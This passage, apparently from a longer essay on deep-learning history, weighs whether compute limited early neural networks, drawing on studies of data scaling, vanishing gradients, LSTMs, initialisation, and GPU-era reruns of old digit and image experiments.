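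Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, ran a similar experiment on images at Google. They noted that over five years GPUs had become more powerful and networks larger, while the usual training set had stayed at a million images. Their own set had 300 million images, which a program had labelled using information from web pages and users' behaviour. About 20% of the labels were wrong. They trained a 101-layer convolutional network on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images, then adapted each version to find objects in photographs. The score rose by a similar amount each time the number of images roughly tripled.

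Sun and colleagues kept the method fixed, but each network made four passes through its images, so the one with 30 times as many images also had 30 times as much training. Other results from the study help separate the effect of more images from that of more training. After 5 million training steps on ImageNet, or about 150 passes, the network scored 34.5 out of 100 at finding objects. On the larger collection, it scored only slightly higher after 12 million steps, at 35.0, but reached 36.8 after 36 million. The additional images seem to have helped largely by giving the network something new to learn from as training continued.

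Making full use of more data also required a bigger network. The larger collection added 3 points to the score of a 152-layer network but less than 2 to that of a 50-layer one. Sun and colleagues suspected that an earlier study had found little benefit from 100 million images because its networks, which were similar to AlexNet, were too small. Their own four passes through the data took two months on 50 GPUs, and they had no time for the ten they had planned.

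The Bell Labs team could have done little with ImageNet in 1998. The computation used to train LeNet-5 would have been enough for the network to process each of ImageNet's 1.2 million contest photographs once, if they were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. A single pass through them with a network of AlexNet's size would have taken nearly thirteen years on LeNet-5's processor. Defenders of the compute-bottleneck thesis can therefore argue that nobody built a large dataset earlier because nobody could have used one.

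### Using compute to replace data

Another defence of the thesis is that compute can make up for missing data. AlexNet and LeNet-5, for example, were trained on altered copies of their training images, cropped and mirrored for AlexNet and distorted for LeNet-5's digits. But a network can learn from such copies only what its programmers already know, such as that a mirrored dog is still a dog.

A program can also guess missing labels. Banko and Brill trained ten classifiers on a million labelled words, had them label more text, and kept the cases on which all ten agreed. With 100 million words of such text, accuracy on "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2%. With 500 million words, it fell to 95.9%. Banko and Brill thought this was probably because the chosen cases were a biased sample, and the bias eventually cancelled out the benefit of more text. Training on the correct labels for the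 full billion words gave 98.8%.

Language-model researchers have recently measured how far compute can replace data, because compute is growing much faster than the supply of text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites an earlier finding that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text, but the benefit of further passes quickly fades. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues limited their models to 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and set no limit on compute. With the usual settings, too many passes made a model worse at predicting new text, and a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. Morgan and Bourlard had seen the same pattern in 1989.

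Kim and colleagues then found better ways to use the compute. They raised weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, to as much as 30 times its usual value. They also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. By extrapolating to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, they estimated that the standard method would need about five times as much text to do as well.

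Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, got more out of 100 million tokens. They saved many versions of a model during training, used each version to help teach the next, and combined the versions' predictions. With 256 passes, this worked as well as a simple reference method with about 12 times as much text. Using 960 passes, which took almost four times as much computation, raised that multiple by less than a tenth, to 12.9.

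Compute can replace a good deal of data, but with steeply diminishing returns. If the same rates applied to images, which nobody has shown, compute could make up for a large part of the 20-fold gap between MNIST and ImageNet. This gives the moderate form of the thesis some support, because weight decay and averaging are simple methods, and AlexNet's builders used both. But Kim and colleagues had to discover in 2025 how strong the weight decay should be, and a researcher with a fast computer in 1998 would have had to discover it too.

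In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tried to train a network without collected data. They started with two randomly initialised networks, one that writes short computer programs and one that learns to predict their output. The training procedure favours programs whose output extends what the second network has recently been learning. As compute increased, the second network got steadily better at predicting real text, images and speech, although the team had used real data only to choose settings such as the learning rate. A network can apparently learn general patterns such as repetition and nesting from computation alone, but not the kind of fact an ImageNet label supplies, such as which dogs English speakers call whippets.

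### Speech, text and photographs

If labelled data was the main limit, giving an old network far more compute but the same data should barely improve it, while giving it more data but the same compute should improve it a lot. Researchers have since tried both on digit recognition. Another test is whether fields with plenty of labelled data adopted neural networks early, without waiting for faster chips.

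Speech recognition does not fit this prediction well. By 1999 the Berkeley group had about 27 times as many labelled slices of sound as AlexNet had images, yet speech researchers turned to neural networks in large numbers only after they had GPUs. This comparison somewhat overstates the amount of speech data, because neighbouring slices sound much alike. Even the Berkeley group had too few recordings for its largest network.

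Text is an even clearer case against the data explanation. A language model learns to predict the next word, so it needs no labels beyond the text itself. Hundreds of billions of words were online by 2001, and the Montreal group had published a neural language model the year before. Scarce labels therefore can't explain why large neural language models became dominant only in the late 2010s, after researchers had gained transformers and much more compute.

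The data explanation fits photographs much better. Hinton's talk *How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters*, which appears to date from a few years before AlexNet, describes two networks his group trained on NORB and Tiny Images. Each learned about 100 million weights, more than AlexNet had, in "a few GPU days". The group had far fewer than a million labels, so it relied mainly on unlabelled images. The networks matched or beat the best existing results on both collections, but they did not persuade the field. Krizhevsky, one of AlexNet's builders, had helped develop these networks, so he had experience of training very large networks on GPUs before he had a million labelled photographs. But he also changed the method by training AlexNet on labels from the start, so the additional labels can't fully explain its success.

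## The mathematics of vanishing and exploding gradients

A fault in the methods could have held neural networks back regardless of how much data and compute researchers had. The best candidate is the vanishing gradient, which follows from the chain rule and which researchers had worked out mathematically by the early 1990s. To test the compute-bottleneck thesis, we need to ask whether faster computers could have overcome this problem and how small a change would have removed it.

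### One factor per layer

Take a network with one unit in each layer, like the two-weight example in the first section but longer. Unit l receives the total input x_l = w_l·y_(l−1) and outputs y_l = f(x_l), where f is the activation curve. The error signal at unit l, δ_l, is the rate at which the error rises with x_l.

1. If x_(l−1) rises slightly, the output of that unit rises by f′(x_(l−1)) times as much, where f′ is the slope of the curve.
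2. The weight w_l multiplies this change, so x_l rises by w_l·f′(x_(l−1)) times the original amount.
3. By the chain rule, δ_(l−1) = δ_l·w_l·f′(x_(l−1)).
4. Repeating this down to the first layer multiplies the error signal by one such factor for every layer it passes.

Backpropagation multiplies the gradient at each layer by the weight and the slope of the activation function. The slope of the logistic sigmoid never exceeds 0.25, so ten layers with weights of 1 shrink the gradient at least a millionfold. If the product of weight and slope exceeds 1 at each layer, the gradient explodes instead.

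| Factor per layer | Signal after 10 layers | Signal after 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.000001 | 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 14,000 |
| 1.5 | 58 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

Larger weights don't reliably prevent vanishing gradients, because they also push units onto the flat parts of the sigmoid curve. Suppose all the weights are equal, and a unit takes an input of 0.5 with no constant term. A weight of 1 gives a factor of 0.24 and a weight of 3 gives 0.45, but a weight of 8 gives only 0.14. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) point out in *Long Short-Term Memory* that a higher learning rate doesn't help either, because it enlarges all the weight changes alike, so distant causes still have almost no influence compared with recent ones.

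In a network with many units per layer, the error signal travels back along every path, and the paths' contributions add up. Some are positive and some negative, so adding units doesn't necessarily strengthen the signal.

The problem is worst in recurrent networks. Because a recurrent network feeds its outputs back in, training one with a single hidden layer on a sequence of 100 time steps is mathematically the same as training a 100-layer network that uses the same weights in every layer.

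### Hochreiter's thesis and the one-unit memory

Sepp Hochreiter analysed the problem in his 1991 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, which Schmidhuber supervised. He estimated how much of the error signal survives each step back through a typical recurrent network at the start of training, assuming an average slope of 0.22 and an average weight of 0.1. Each step then multiplies the signal along any one path by 0.022. In a network of 16 units, adding up paths with random signs raises this factor about fourfold (the square root of 16), so the signal still shrinks more than tenfold at every step.

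Hochreiter concluded that the product of all these factors is very hard to keep near one, because it rises or falls exponentially as the weights change. Researchers started with weights near zero to avoid extreme values that training would later have to undo, and this made the product tiny. Some of Hochreiter's test runs took up to a week on shared Sun workstations, and he lacked the computing power to compare algorithms as thoroughly as he wanted. But his diagnosis came from algebra, so a faster machine would not have changed it.

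Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, showed that the problem does not arise only from badly chosen weights. In their task, a network reads a sequence and then assigns it to one of two classes. Only the first few values determine the class, and the rest are noise. A single unit can store the answer. Its state follows a_t = w·tanh(a_(t−1)) + h_t, where h_t is the input at step t. If w is greater than 1, the unit has two resting states, one positive and one negative, and a little noise cannot push it from one to the other.

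In their experiment, gradient descent had to find the first three inputs and the weight w for sequences of 20 steps. They made 18 runs for each combination of starting weight and noise level. Training rarely succeeded when the noise was strong or the starting weight was small. They then fixed the starting weight at 1.25 and lengthened the sequences, which made success extremely rare. The task had so few adjustable parameters that the failures could not have happened because the network was too small.

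They also proved a theorem that explains the failure. A network that stores information reliably has resting states that draw nearby states towards them, so the effect of any small disturbance shrinks from step to step. The gradient shrinks in the same way, because it measures how a small change at an early step affects the final error. With w = 1.25, for example, the unit rests at about a = 0.89, where the slope of tanh is about 0.50. Each step back multiplies the gradient by 1.25 × 0.50, or about 0.62, and after 20 steps only one part in 15,000 remains. A network of this kind therefore can't both resist noise and learn efficiently by gradient descent over long spans.

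Bengio and colleagues claimed that training became less and less efficient as the span grew, not that it was impossible. On some tasks they could avoid the problem by starting with short sequences, which quickly brought the weights into the right region.

### A memory cell with a factor of one

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's answer was the LSTM, a recurrent network built around units that multiply the error signal by exactly one at each step back. For a unit connected to itself, the multiplier is w·f′, which is always one if the weight w is 1 and the unit outputs its total input unchanged. Such a unit holds its value and adds whatever comes in.

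That alone is not enough, because the same incoming weight would have to let relevant inputs in and keep irrelevant ones out. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber therefore added gates, which are ordinary units with outputs between 0 and 1 that multiply other signals. The content s of a memory cell changes by the rule

s(t) = s(t−1) + (input gate) × (new input),

and the cell's output is the output gate times a squashed version of s. When the input gate is near 0, new inputs leave the content alone. When the output gate is near 0, the content doesn't affect the rest of the network. Training sets the weights that control the gates.

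This design avoids the conflict that Bengio and colleagues found. The memory cell has no resting state to pull its content back, so a disturbance neither grows nor fades, and the gate protects the content from noise. The design also needs only about as much arithmetic per weight at each time step as ordinary backpropagation through a recurrent network.

In one test, the network read a sequence of symbols and had to predict the last one, which always matched the first. The table compares the LSTM with recurrent networks trained by real-time recurrent learning and backpropagation through time, two standard ways of computing the gradient. It also includes Schmidhuber's earlier "chunker", which shortens a sequence by leaving out the symbols it can predict.

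| Method | Steps to bridge | Successful runs | Training sequences needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time recurrent learning | 4 | 78% at best | 1,043,000 |
| Real-time recurrent learning | 10 | 0% | Over 5 million |
| Backpropagation through time | 100 | 0% | Over 5 million |
| Chunker | 100 | 33% | 32,400 |
| LSTM | 100 | 100% | 5,040 |

When Hochreiter and Schmidhuber replaced the predictable symbols in the middle with random ones, the chunker failed too, but the LSTM still succeeded every time. In a harder version, the LSTM retained information across 1,000 steps. They also gave it sequences of at least 1,000 random numbers and trained it to add the two marked numbers in each. After 853,000 training sequences, an LSTM with 93 weights made one mistake in 2,560 tests.

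These tasks were all artificial. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber stopped each run after 5 million sequences because they had limited computing time, so they did not show that the older methods would have failed in a much longer run.

The LSTM counts against the view that the missing ideas had to wait for better hardware, because two researchers found it with the computers of the 1990s. But most researchers still gave up on neural networks in the years after 1997. Solving the vanishing gradient problem for recurrent networks did not by itself make them competitive, as one would expect if they also lacked compute or data.

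### How many layers a faster computer buys

Suppose training has to move the first layer's weights a fixed distance. If each extra layer cuts the signal to a quarter, those weights move a quarter as far per step, and training takes four times as many steps. A computer 1,000 times faster would then offset the slowdown from about five extra layers. Schmidhuber's estimate implies that the price of computing fell 25,000-fold from 1990 to 2012, which would offset about seven extra layers in total, or seven extra time steps in a recurrent network. The LSTM, by contrast, bridged 1,000 time steps on 1997 hardware.

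If each layer instead keeps 90% of the signal, the same 25,000-fold improvement allows 96 more layers. Faster hardware can therefore make up for mild shrinkage but not severe shrinkage.

With the LSTM, the computation needed for a longer memory grows much more slowly. In the harder version of the symbol task, the same network of 364 weights needed 30,000 training sequences to bridge 50 steps and 203,000 to bridge 1,000. Since the sequences were also about 16 times as long, a span 20 times as long took roughly 100 times as much arithmetic, and a researcher could realistically wait for a computer that much faster.

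In an ordinary deep network, each layer has its own weights, so larger steps for the early layers can compensate for their weak gradient signal. In a recurrent network, every time step uses the same weights, and the strong signal from recent steps dominates the weak signal from earlier ones. Bengio and colleagues tried to correct this imbalance by rescaling each time step's contribution. Their method worked better than plain backpropagation, but its performance still declined as the sequences grew longer.

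Researchers could also use computing power for methods that don't need a gradient. Bengio and colleagues tested simulated annealing, which makes random changes to the weights and usually keeps those that help. It did well on all three test problems but took about ten times as long to train as the other methods. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber later solved one of the three faster than any published method, including their own, by guessing all the weights at random until a network worked. But the largest of these networks had only 25 weights, and guessing becomes hopeless for networks with many weights or weights that need precise values.

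Ohad Shamir of the Weizmann Institute proved in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2018) that the number of training steps can grow at least exponentially with depth, even when the steps are very large. He considered a chain of units without activation curves, whose output is the input times the product of all the weights. The result holds for a standard way to start, which is to draw each weight from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The average size of a weight is then about 0.8, so the product of many weights is almost certainly tiny. Starting all the weights close to 1 doesn't help if the correct product is negative, because the weights first shrink together and then barely move for a very long time.

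Shamir's proof covers only networks with one unit per layer. In experiments with 25 units per layer and up to eight layers, he found signs of the same exponential growth on one deliberately awkward task. He stressed that these results don't rule out learning in deep linear networks generally, and that other starting weights or adaptive step sizes might avoid the problem. His theorem also doesn't explain why plain gradient descent often works well in practice on wider networks.

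*Advances in Optimizing Recurrent Networks* (2012) puts the practical limit for recurrent networks at tens or hundreds of steps, depending on the task. Beyond that, gradient descent reaches a good solution from very few random starting points.

### Starting weights that preserve the signal

The factors do not have to be smaller than one. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied networks in which the initial weights of each layer form an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a list of numbers without changing its length. In a linear network, a signal can pass through any number of such layers without growing or shrinking. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks of up to 100 layers on MNIST and found that, with these initial weights, the number of training steps hardly depended on depth, although each step takes more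 computation in a deeper network.

They compared this with random weights scaled to preserve the signal's length on average, and training with those weights slowed as depth increased. Even when the average length is preserved, a product of many random matrices stretches the signal enormously in a few directions and flattens it in most others. At around six layers, the depth of many practical networks of the time, the difference was modest.

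In these experiments with linear networks trained on digits, random orthogonal weights sped up learning as much as unsupervised pre-training did. This helps explain why Hinton's pre-training method of 2006 made deep networks trainable and why researchers could later drop it.

Linear networks can't do anything that a single layer can't, so the theory also has to cover units with curved activations. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, did this for very wide networks with random weights. If each layer has N units and the weights have variance σ²/N, then each step back multiplies the average squared error signal by

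χ = σ² × (average squared slope of the activation curve).

If χ is below 1, gradients vanish, and different inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers. If χ is above 1, gradients explode, and nearly identical inputs drift apart. For χ below 1, the theory gives a depth scale of −1/ln χ, which is about 9 layers for χ = 0.9 and 99 layers for χ = 0.99. In experiments on MNIST and on small photographs, Schoenholz and colleagues could train only networks that were not much deeper than this scale.

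By this formula, the early starting weights were far too small. The squared slope of the logistic curve is at most 1/16, so σ² has to be at least 16. In Hochreiter's example with 16 units, σ² was about 0.2, which is about 75 times too small. The tanh curve has a slope of 1 at its centre, so it needs a σ² of only about 1. Researchers of the period knew tanh well, and Bengio and colleagues used it in their one-unit memory.

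*The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) disputes the explanation that goes with this theory, objecting that nobody in this line of work defines "signal propagation". The theory tracks how similar two inputs remain from layer to layer, and adding a constant to the data can change that similarity greatly without destroying any information. The objection weakens the claim that information fails to get through, but it does not affect the formula for the gradient.

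In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (2018), Xiao, Bahri and colleagues at Google trained plain convolutional networks of up to 10,000 layers with tanh units, without the design changes that other researchers relied on for great depth. At the start of training, the weights at the centre of each patch formed an orthogonal matrix, and the other weights in the patch were zero. Deeper networks did not take more passes through the data to train. In a related test with 4,000 layers, a network that started with ordinary random weights was still below 60% accuracy on MNIST after about 60 passes, while one that started with orthogonal weights reached 95% after about seven.

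This is strong evidence that the vanishing gradient was a problem of starting weights rather than an inherent limit of deep networks. The remedy takes almost no computing power, and its ingredients were old. Xiao and colleagues based one version on a construction that mathematicians had published in 1994 for analysing signals. The moderate form of the thesis is consistent with a fix this small. But nobody worked out this theory until more than twenty years after Hochreiter's diagnosis, when deep networks were already successful.

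Great depth also did little on its own to improve accuracy. The 10,000-layer network got 99% of the MNIST test digits right, about the same as LeNet-5 in 1998, but used roughly 180,000 times as much arithmetic per image. Xiao and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving after tens or hundreds of layers, and suspected that the newer designs they had left out do more than make training easier.

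### Why the digit readers escaped

Vanishing gradients hardly affected most of the networks that people used in the 1980s and 1990s. NETtalk and the Berkeley speech networks usually had one hidden layer, so the error signal passed back through only one set of factors. LeNet-5 had seven layers, but even if each of the six steps between them had halved the signal, 1/64 of it would have reached the first layer. Weight sharing also helped, because each weight in LeNet-5's first layer applied at 784 positions in the image and its gradient was the sum of the contributions from all of them.

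AlexNet was only slightly deeper than LeNet-5, with eight layers of adjustable weights. The results of Saxe and colleagues suggest that, at that depth, reasonably scaled random weights slow training only a little. The vanishing gradient is therefore a poor explanation for the long gap between LeNet-5 and AlexNet. It explains much better why recurrent networks struggled with long sequences and why researchers so often failed to train networks with many fully connected layers, although Schmidhuber's group trained such networks on a GPU in 2010.

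## Experiments that rerun old methods on newer hardware, and new methods on old problems

At IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, Switzerland, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) ran the closest thing yet to a direct test of the strong form of the thesis. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, they asked whether deep multilayer perceptrons trained by backpropagation really failed, or just needed more training time. Few people had tried to find out, because training a large one on an ordinary processor could take months. The group, which included Schmidhuber, used a graphics card instead.

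### Plain backpropagation on a graphics card

The group deliberately used an old-fashioned method without convolution. The units used a scaled tanh curve that LeCun and colleagues had described in 1998, and the starting weights were random numbers between −0.05 and 0.05. The program adjusted the weights after every image by ordinary gradient descent, with steps that shrank during training. The group used no unsupervised pre-training or dropout, and not even momentum, a refinement from the 1980s that carries part of each step over into the next.

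The networks were trained to recognize the MNIST digits. Before every pass through the training images, the program distorted each image in a new way, so a network hardly ever trained on the same image twice. The program rotated or slanted each digit by up to 15 degrees (half that for 1s and 7s, which look alike), stretched or shrank it, and rippled its strokes to imitate small uncontrolled movements of the hand.

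| Units in each hidden layer | Weights | Test error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 500 | 1.3 million | 0.49% | 23 hours |
| 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 3.3 million | 0.46% | 44 hours |
| 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 6.7 million | 0.41% | 67 hours |
| 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 12.1 million | 0.35% | 114.5 hours |
| Nine layers of 1,000 | 8.9 million | 0.44% | 108 hours |

The best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits. The previous records were 39 errors, by a convolutional network with unsupervised pre-training, and 40, by one trained on distorted digits. With so few errors, chance alone could easily move each count by about six. It is therefore safer to conclude that plain perceptrons had caught up with the more complex methods than that they did significantly better, as Cireşan and colleagues claimed. Catching up was still a surprise, because the best fully connected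 network in LeCun's 1998 tests had misread 245 digits when they were not straightened first.

The graphics card trained the networks about 40 times as fast as a processor of the day. Without it, the best network would have taken about six months to train instead of just under five days. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that processors had been at least 20 times slower when researchers first tested perceptrons on MNIST, so the same run would have taken at least ten years at that time. They concluded that "ongoing hardware progress may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", but they expected methods that combined the two to prevail. In SwissCognitive's *interview with jurgen schmidhuber* (2021), Schmidhuber recalled that a reviewer had called the result a "wake-up call to the machine learning community".

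The experiment was probably possible in the 1990s, even though it would have taken ten years on an ordinary processor. Each training run made more than 10¹⁵ weight updates. At six FLOP per update, the best network used about 10¹⁶ FLOP. This is a few thousand times LeNet-5's training compute, but probably only a few times what the Berkeley speech group used on its largest network in 1999. A laboratory with hardware like Berkeley's could probably have trained the record-breaking digit reader in a few months, about ten years before anyone did.

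### Distorted digits and lucky starting weights

The group's later work helps separate the effect of faster hardware from that of the distortions. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) describes small networks with a single hidden layer of 800 units. Seven trained on the original digits had an average error of 1.8%, and seven trained on distorted digits averaged 0.7%. The best network of 2010 had about 18 times as many weights as these and halved the error to 0.35%. Distorting the digits therefore reduced the error by a larger factor than enlarging the network did.

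According to *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013), plain backpropagation reached a 0.95% error rate with slightly shifted digits instead of distorted ones. LeNet-5 had achieved the same rate in 1998, also without distortions and with a tiny fraction of the compute. On this benchmark, much more computation could make up for the lack of convolution, but reducing the error much further required distortions.

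Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, three researchers at Microsoft, introduced the rippling of the strokes in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), and wrote that the most important practice was to get a training set "as large as possible". The 2010 experiment can't show what compute alone would have achieved, because it used such distortions. If we count them as a method, the experiment did not use the methods of 1990 unchanged. It did if we count them as data, but then it changed data and compute together. Data and compute are also hard to separate in practice, because distorting all the digits took a processor 93 seconds per pass, and the 2010 group had to move part of that work to the graphics card as well.

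The starting weights were a less obvious advantage. The formula of Schoenholz and colleagues gives χ ≈ 1.09 for a layer of 1,000 of these tanh units with weights between −0.05 and 0.05, as long as the units are not saturated. This is very close to 1, where the error signal neither vanishes nor explodes. With weights between −0.01 and 0.01, χ would have been 0.04, and each layer would have cut the signal to about a fifth. The group did not explain its choice, and the theory appeared six years later. Someone who repeated the experiment with smaller weights might have concluded that deep perceptrons don't work.

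The nine-layer network misclassified three more digits out of 10,000 than a four-layer one with fewer weights, a difference that could easily be chance. Since it trained successfully, it is evidence against the belief that backpropagation fails in deep networks. It doesn't support the idea that adding layers to a plain perceptron keeps improving it.

MNIST was also becoming too easy a test to show such differences. In 2011 the group averaged the answers of seven large networks, six of which had learned from digits squeezed or stretched to a particular width. This committee had an error rate of 0.31%, so using roughly seven times the compute had removed four errors. Many of the digits it still misread had missing parts or strange strokes. A committee of seven small networks reached 0.43%, about as good as the nine-layer network.

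### The same method on harder images

The group next tried its method on convolutional networks in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011). It used the same tanh units and range of starting weights, with plain gradient descent. The main difference from LeNet-5's design was max-pooling, which passes on the largest of several neighbouring outputs instead of their average.

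One of the benchmarks was CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The results can be used to compare the effects of extra compute and extra variety in the training images.

| Groups of units per layer | Random shifts of the images | Test error | Time per training pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 28.9% | 93 seconds |
| 100 | Up to 5% | 20.3% | 111 seconds |
| 200 | Up to 5% | 19.9% | 248 seconds |
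| 300 | Up to 5% | 19.5% | 532 seconds |
| 400 | Up to 5% | 19.5% | 875 seconds |

Shifting the images lowered the error by almost nine percentage points and made each pass take a fifth longer. Then making the network four times as wide made each pass take nearly eight times as long, but lowered the error by less than one more point. The weak form of the thesis predicts this kind of small improvement from added computation.

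But fast hardware helped the group discover this. For their largest networks, the graphics card cut a training pass from over 35 hours on a processor to 35 minutes. This let them repeat most experiments several times and compare many designs, which is how Moravec had expected faster computers to help.

In February 2012, seven months before AlexNet, the group published much stronger results in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012), again using tanh units and no pre-training. A committee of eight networks reduced the best error on CIFAR-10 from 18.5% to 11.2%. Another network learned to classify 3,755 handwritten Chinese characters from about 939,000 training images. It misclassified 6.5% of the test characters, against 10.0% for the best earlier method. Training it would have taken more than a year without a graphics card.

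The Chinese character result is probably the best evidence for the strong form. The training set was nearly as large as the ImageNet contest's and had more categories, and the network worked without ReLUs or dropout. But a character on a plain background is much easier to recognize than an animal in a cluttered photograph, and the images were only 48 pixels wide. The network also used max-pooling, which according to Schmidhuber dates from 1993. So the result supports a slightly relaxed version of the strong form, in which researchers may make one small change to the layers and distort the images.

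The same paper estimates that computers had become more than 60,000 times faster since the early 1990s, and that well-written GPU code added another factor of 50 to 100. Together these give a speedup of at least three million times, far more than the "thousands of times" in Hinton's 2012 lecture. The combined figure measures the best available speed rather than the amount of computing a fixed budget could buy.

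### The 1989 digit reader with modern methods

Karpathy's 2022 reconstruction of the Bell Labs zip-code network tests newer methods on an old problem. He kept the network's size fixed and gave it modern training methods, more data, or both. Students can repeat the exercise with the notebooks in Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"*.

The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy used MNIST digits, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, and drew 7,291 of them for training and 2,007 for testing. He used plain gradient descent instead of the original team's more complicated method. His version misread 82 test digits, and the 1989 network misread 102 in its own test set. The results are close enough for him to compare his own runs with each other, but his error counts don't carry over to real postcodes.

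| | 7,291 training digits | 50,000 training digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 82 errors | 54 errors |
| Modern methods | 32 errors | 24 errors |

Modern methods cut the errors by about 60%, and seven times as much data cut them by a third. The two gains partly overlap. With modern methods, the extra data removed only eight more errors, perhaps because several of these methods also reduce overfitting. A difference of eight is also small enough that chance may explain part of it.

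Karpathy added the modern methods one after another, so his results show roughly where the improvement came from.

| Change, added to the previous ones | Passes through the data | Test errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 82 |
| A different error measure (cross-entropy) | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight | 23 | 72 |
| Random shifts of up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout and ReLUs | 80 | 32 |

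Shifting the images helped the most, as it had in the Lugano experiments. The new error measure eliminated all errors on the training digits but slightly increased those on the test digits. Replacing tanh with ReLUs in the original network brought no substantial gain on its own, so Karpathy credited most of the improvement from the last step to dropout.

Karpathy found that using extra computing to make more passes through the original data, without these changes, did not substantially improve the results. This is to be expected, because the network already fitted nearly all of its training digits.

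The modern methods were also practical in 1989. Making 80 passes instead of 23 would have taken the Bell Labs workstation nearly twelve days instead of three. Training on the larger dataset would have taken it about three months, because Karpathy made 100 passes through 50,000 digits, about 30 times as many presentations as in the original run. For this network, better methods reduced error more than additional data did and needed far less computing. Bell Labs could have had an error rate of about 1.6% on digits like these with the machine it owned, if its researchers had known these methods.

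This is a serious problem for the strong form, and at first sight for the moderate form too, because the missing ideas would have been useful without a faster computer. Defenders of the moderate form can reply that researchers would have found the fixes sooner if an experiment had taken 90 seconds, as it did on Karpathy's laptop, instead of three days. Shifting images by a pixel is a simple idea, and the Bell Labs team was training on distorted digits by 1998.

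Karpathy drew a conclusion much closer to the moderate form. After these changes, he ran out of easy improvements, and he tried a few others, including a very small transformer, without success. He wrote that if he had travelled back to 1989, he would have been "upper-bounded in my ability to further improve the system without a bigger computer". He thought many other inventions of the past 33 years matter only in much larger networks. His statement about bigger computers is an informed judgment rather than a result of the experiment, because he did not train an enlarged version of the 1989 network with the original methods and data, which would have isolated the effect of size.

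### Plain perceptrons on photographs

On MNIST, a big enough perceptron could match a convolutional network. Researchers have since tested whether this holds for photographs, where a network without convolution has to learn from examples that an object stays the same when it moves. Lin, Memisevic and Konda (2015), in *How far can we go without convolution*, reached about 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with fully connected networks, but they needed unsupervised pre-training and narrow layers between the wide ones. Distorting the images raised the accuracy to 78%, still ten points below what they considered a decent convolutional network.

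Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) went much further in *Scaling MLPs*. They reported finding no published ImageNet result for a multilayer perceptron, even though most deep learning theory is about such networks. Their own perceptrons were modern, with ReLU-like units, normalization, a recent optimizer, and skip connections, which let a signal bypass a layer. They described ReLUs with normalization as the minimum they needed for training to succeed at every scale they tried.

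The table gives the accuracy of their largest networks on two benchmarks. ResNet-18 is a standard convolutional network based on a design from 2015.

| Network and training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, trained on the benchmark alone | 75.4% | 31.7% |
| Perceptron, first trained on 12 million other labelled images | 94.2% | 43.3% |
| ResNet-18, trained on the benchmark alone | 93.2% | 69.7% |

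Without additional data, the perceptrons did far worse than the convolutional network, ResNet-18. With 12 million additional images, they matched it on small photographs but not on ImageNet. Part of the remaining gap may come from image size, since the perceptrons received images of only 64 by 64 pixels, while ResNet-18 received them at full resolution. Off-centre objects also reduced the perceptrons' accuracy. When Bachmann and colleagues averaged the perceptron's predictions over 100 random crops of each image, its accuracy on ImageNet rose to 51.5%.

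The largest perceptron had 124 million weights and made 800 passes through the 12 million images. This took about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, 15 times AlexNet's training compute, though a single modern GPU could do it in about four days. The extra compute still did not make up for the missing structure.

Data limited these networks more than their size did. Bachmann and colleagues found that the best way to use ten times as much compute is to make a perceptron about 2.2 times larger and train it on about 4.5 times as many images. For transformers, it is best to increase both equally. Distortions mattered even more than they had on digits. A perceptron first trained on the 12 million images without distortions scored 69.9% on CIFAR-10, lower than one trained with distortions on only CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images.

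These results count against the view that enough compute can replace a good design. They don't refute the strong form of the compute-bottleneck thesis, though, because convolution had been published by 1989. In early 2011, Cireşan and colleagues got 80.5% on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network that used tanh units and plain gradient descent. Neither Lin's team in 2015 nor Bachmann's in 2023 did as well with a perceptron trained on that benchmark alone, even with newer methods available, so on photographs convolution helped more than the later improvements combined.

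### An enlarged language model

For text, we have a more direct comparison between enlarging an old network and modernizing it. In *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models*, Sun and Iyyer (2021) returned to the 2003 version of the Montreal language model, which passes the previous five words through a single hidden layer of tanh units to predict the next word.

Sun and Iyyer trained several versions on a collection of Wikipedia articles and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a network predicts the next word better. A perplexity of 100 means that the network's average uncertainty about the next word equals that of a choice between 100 equally likely words.

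| Network | Weights | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 design, small | 32 million | 216 |
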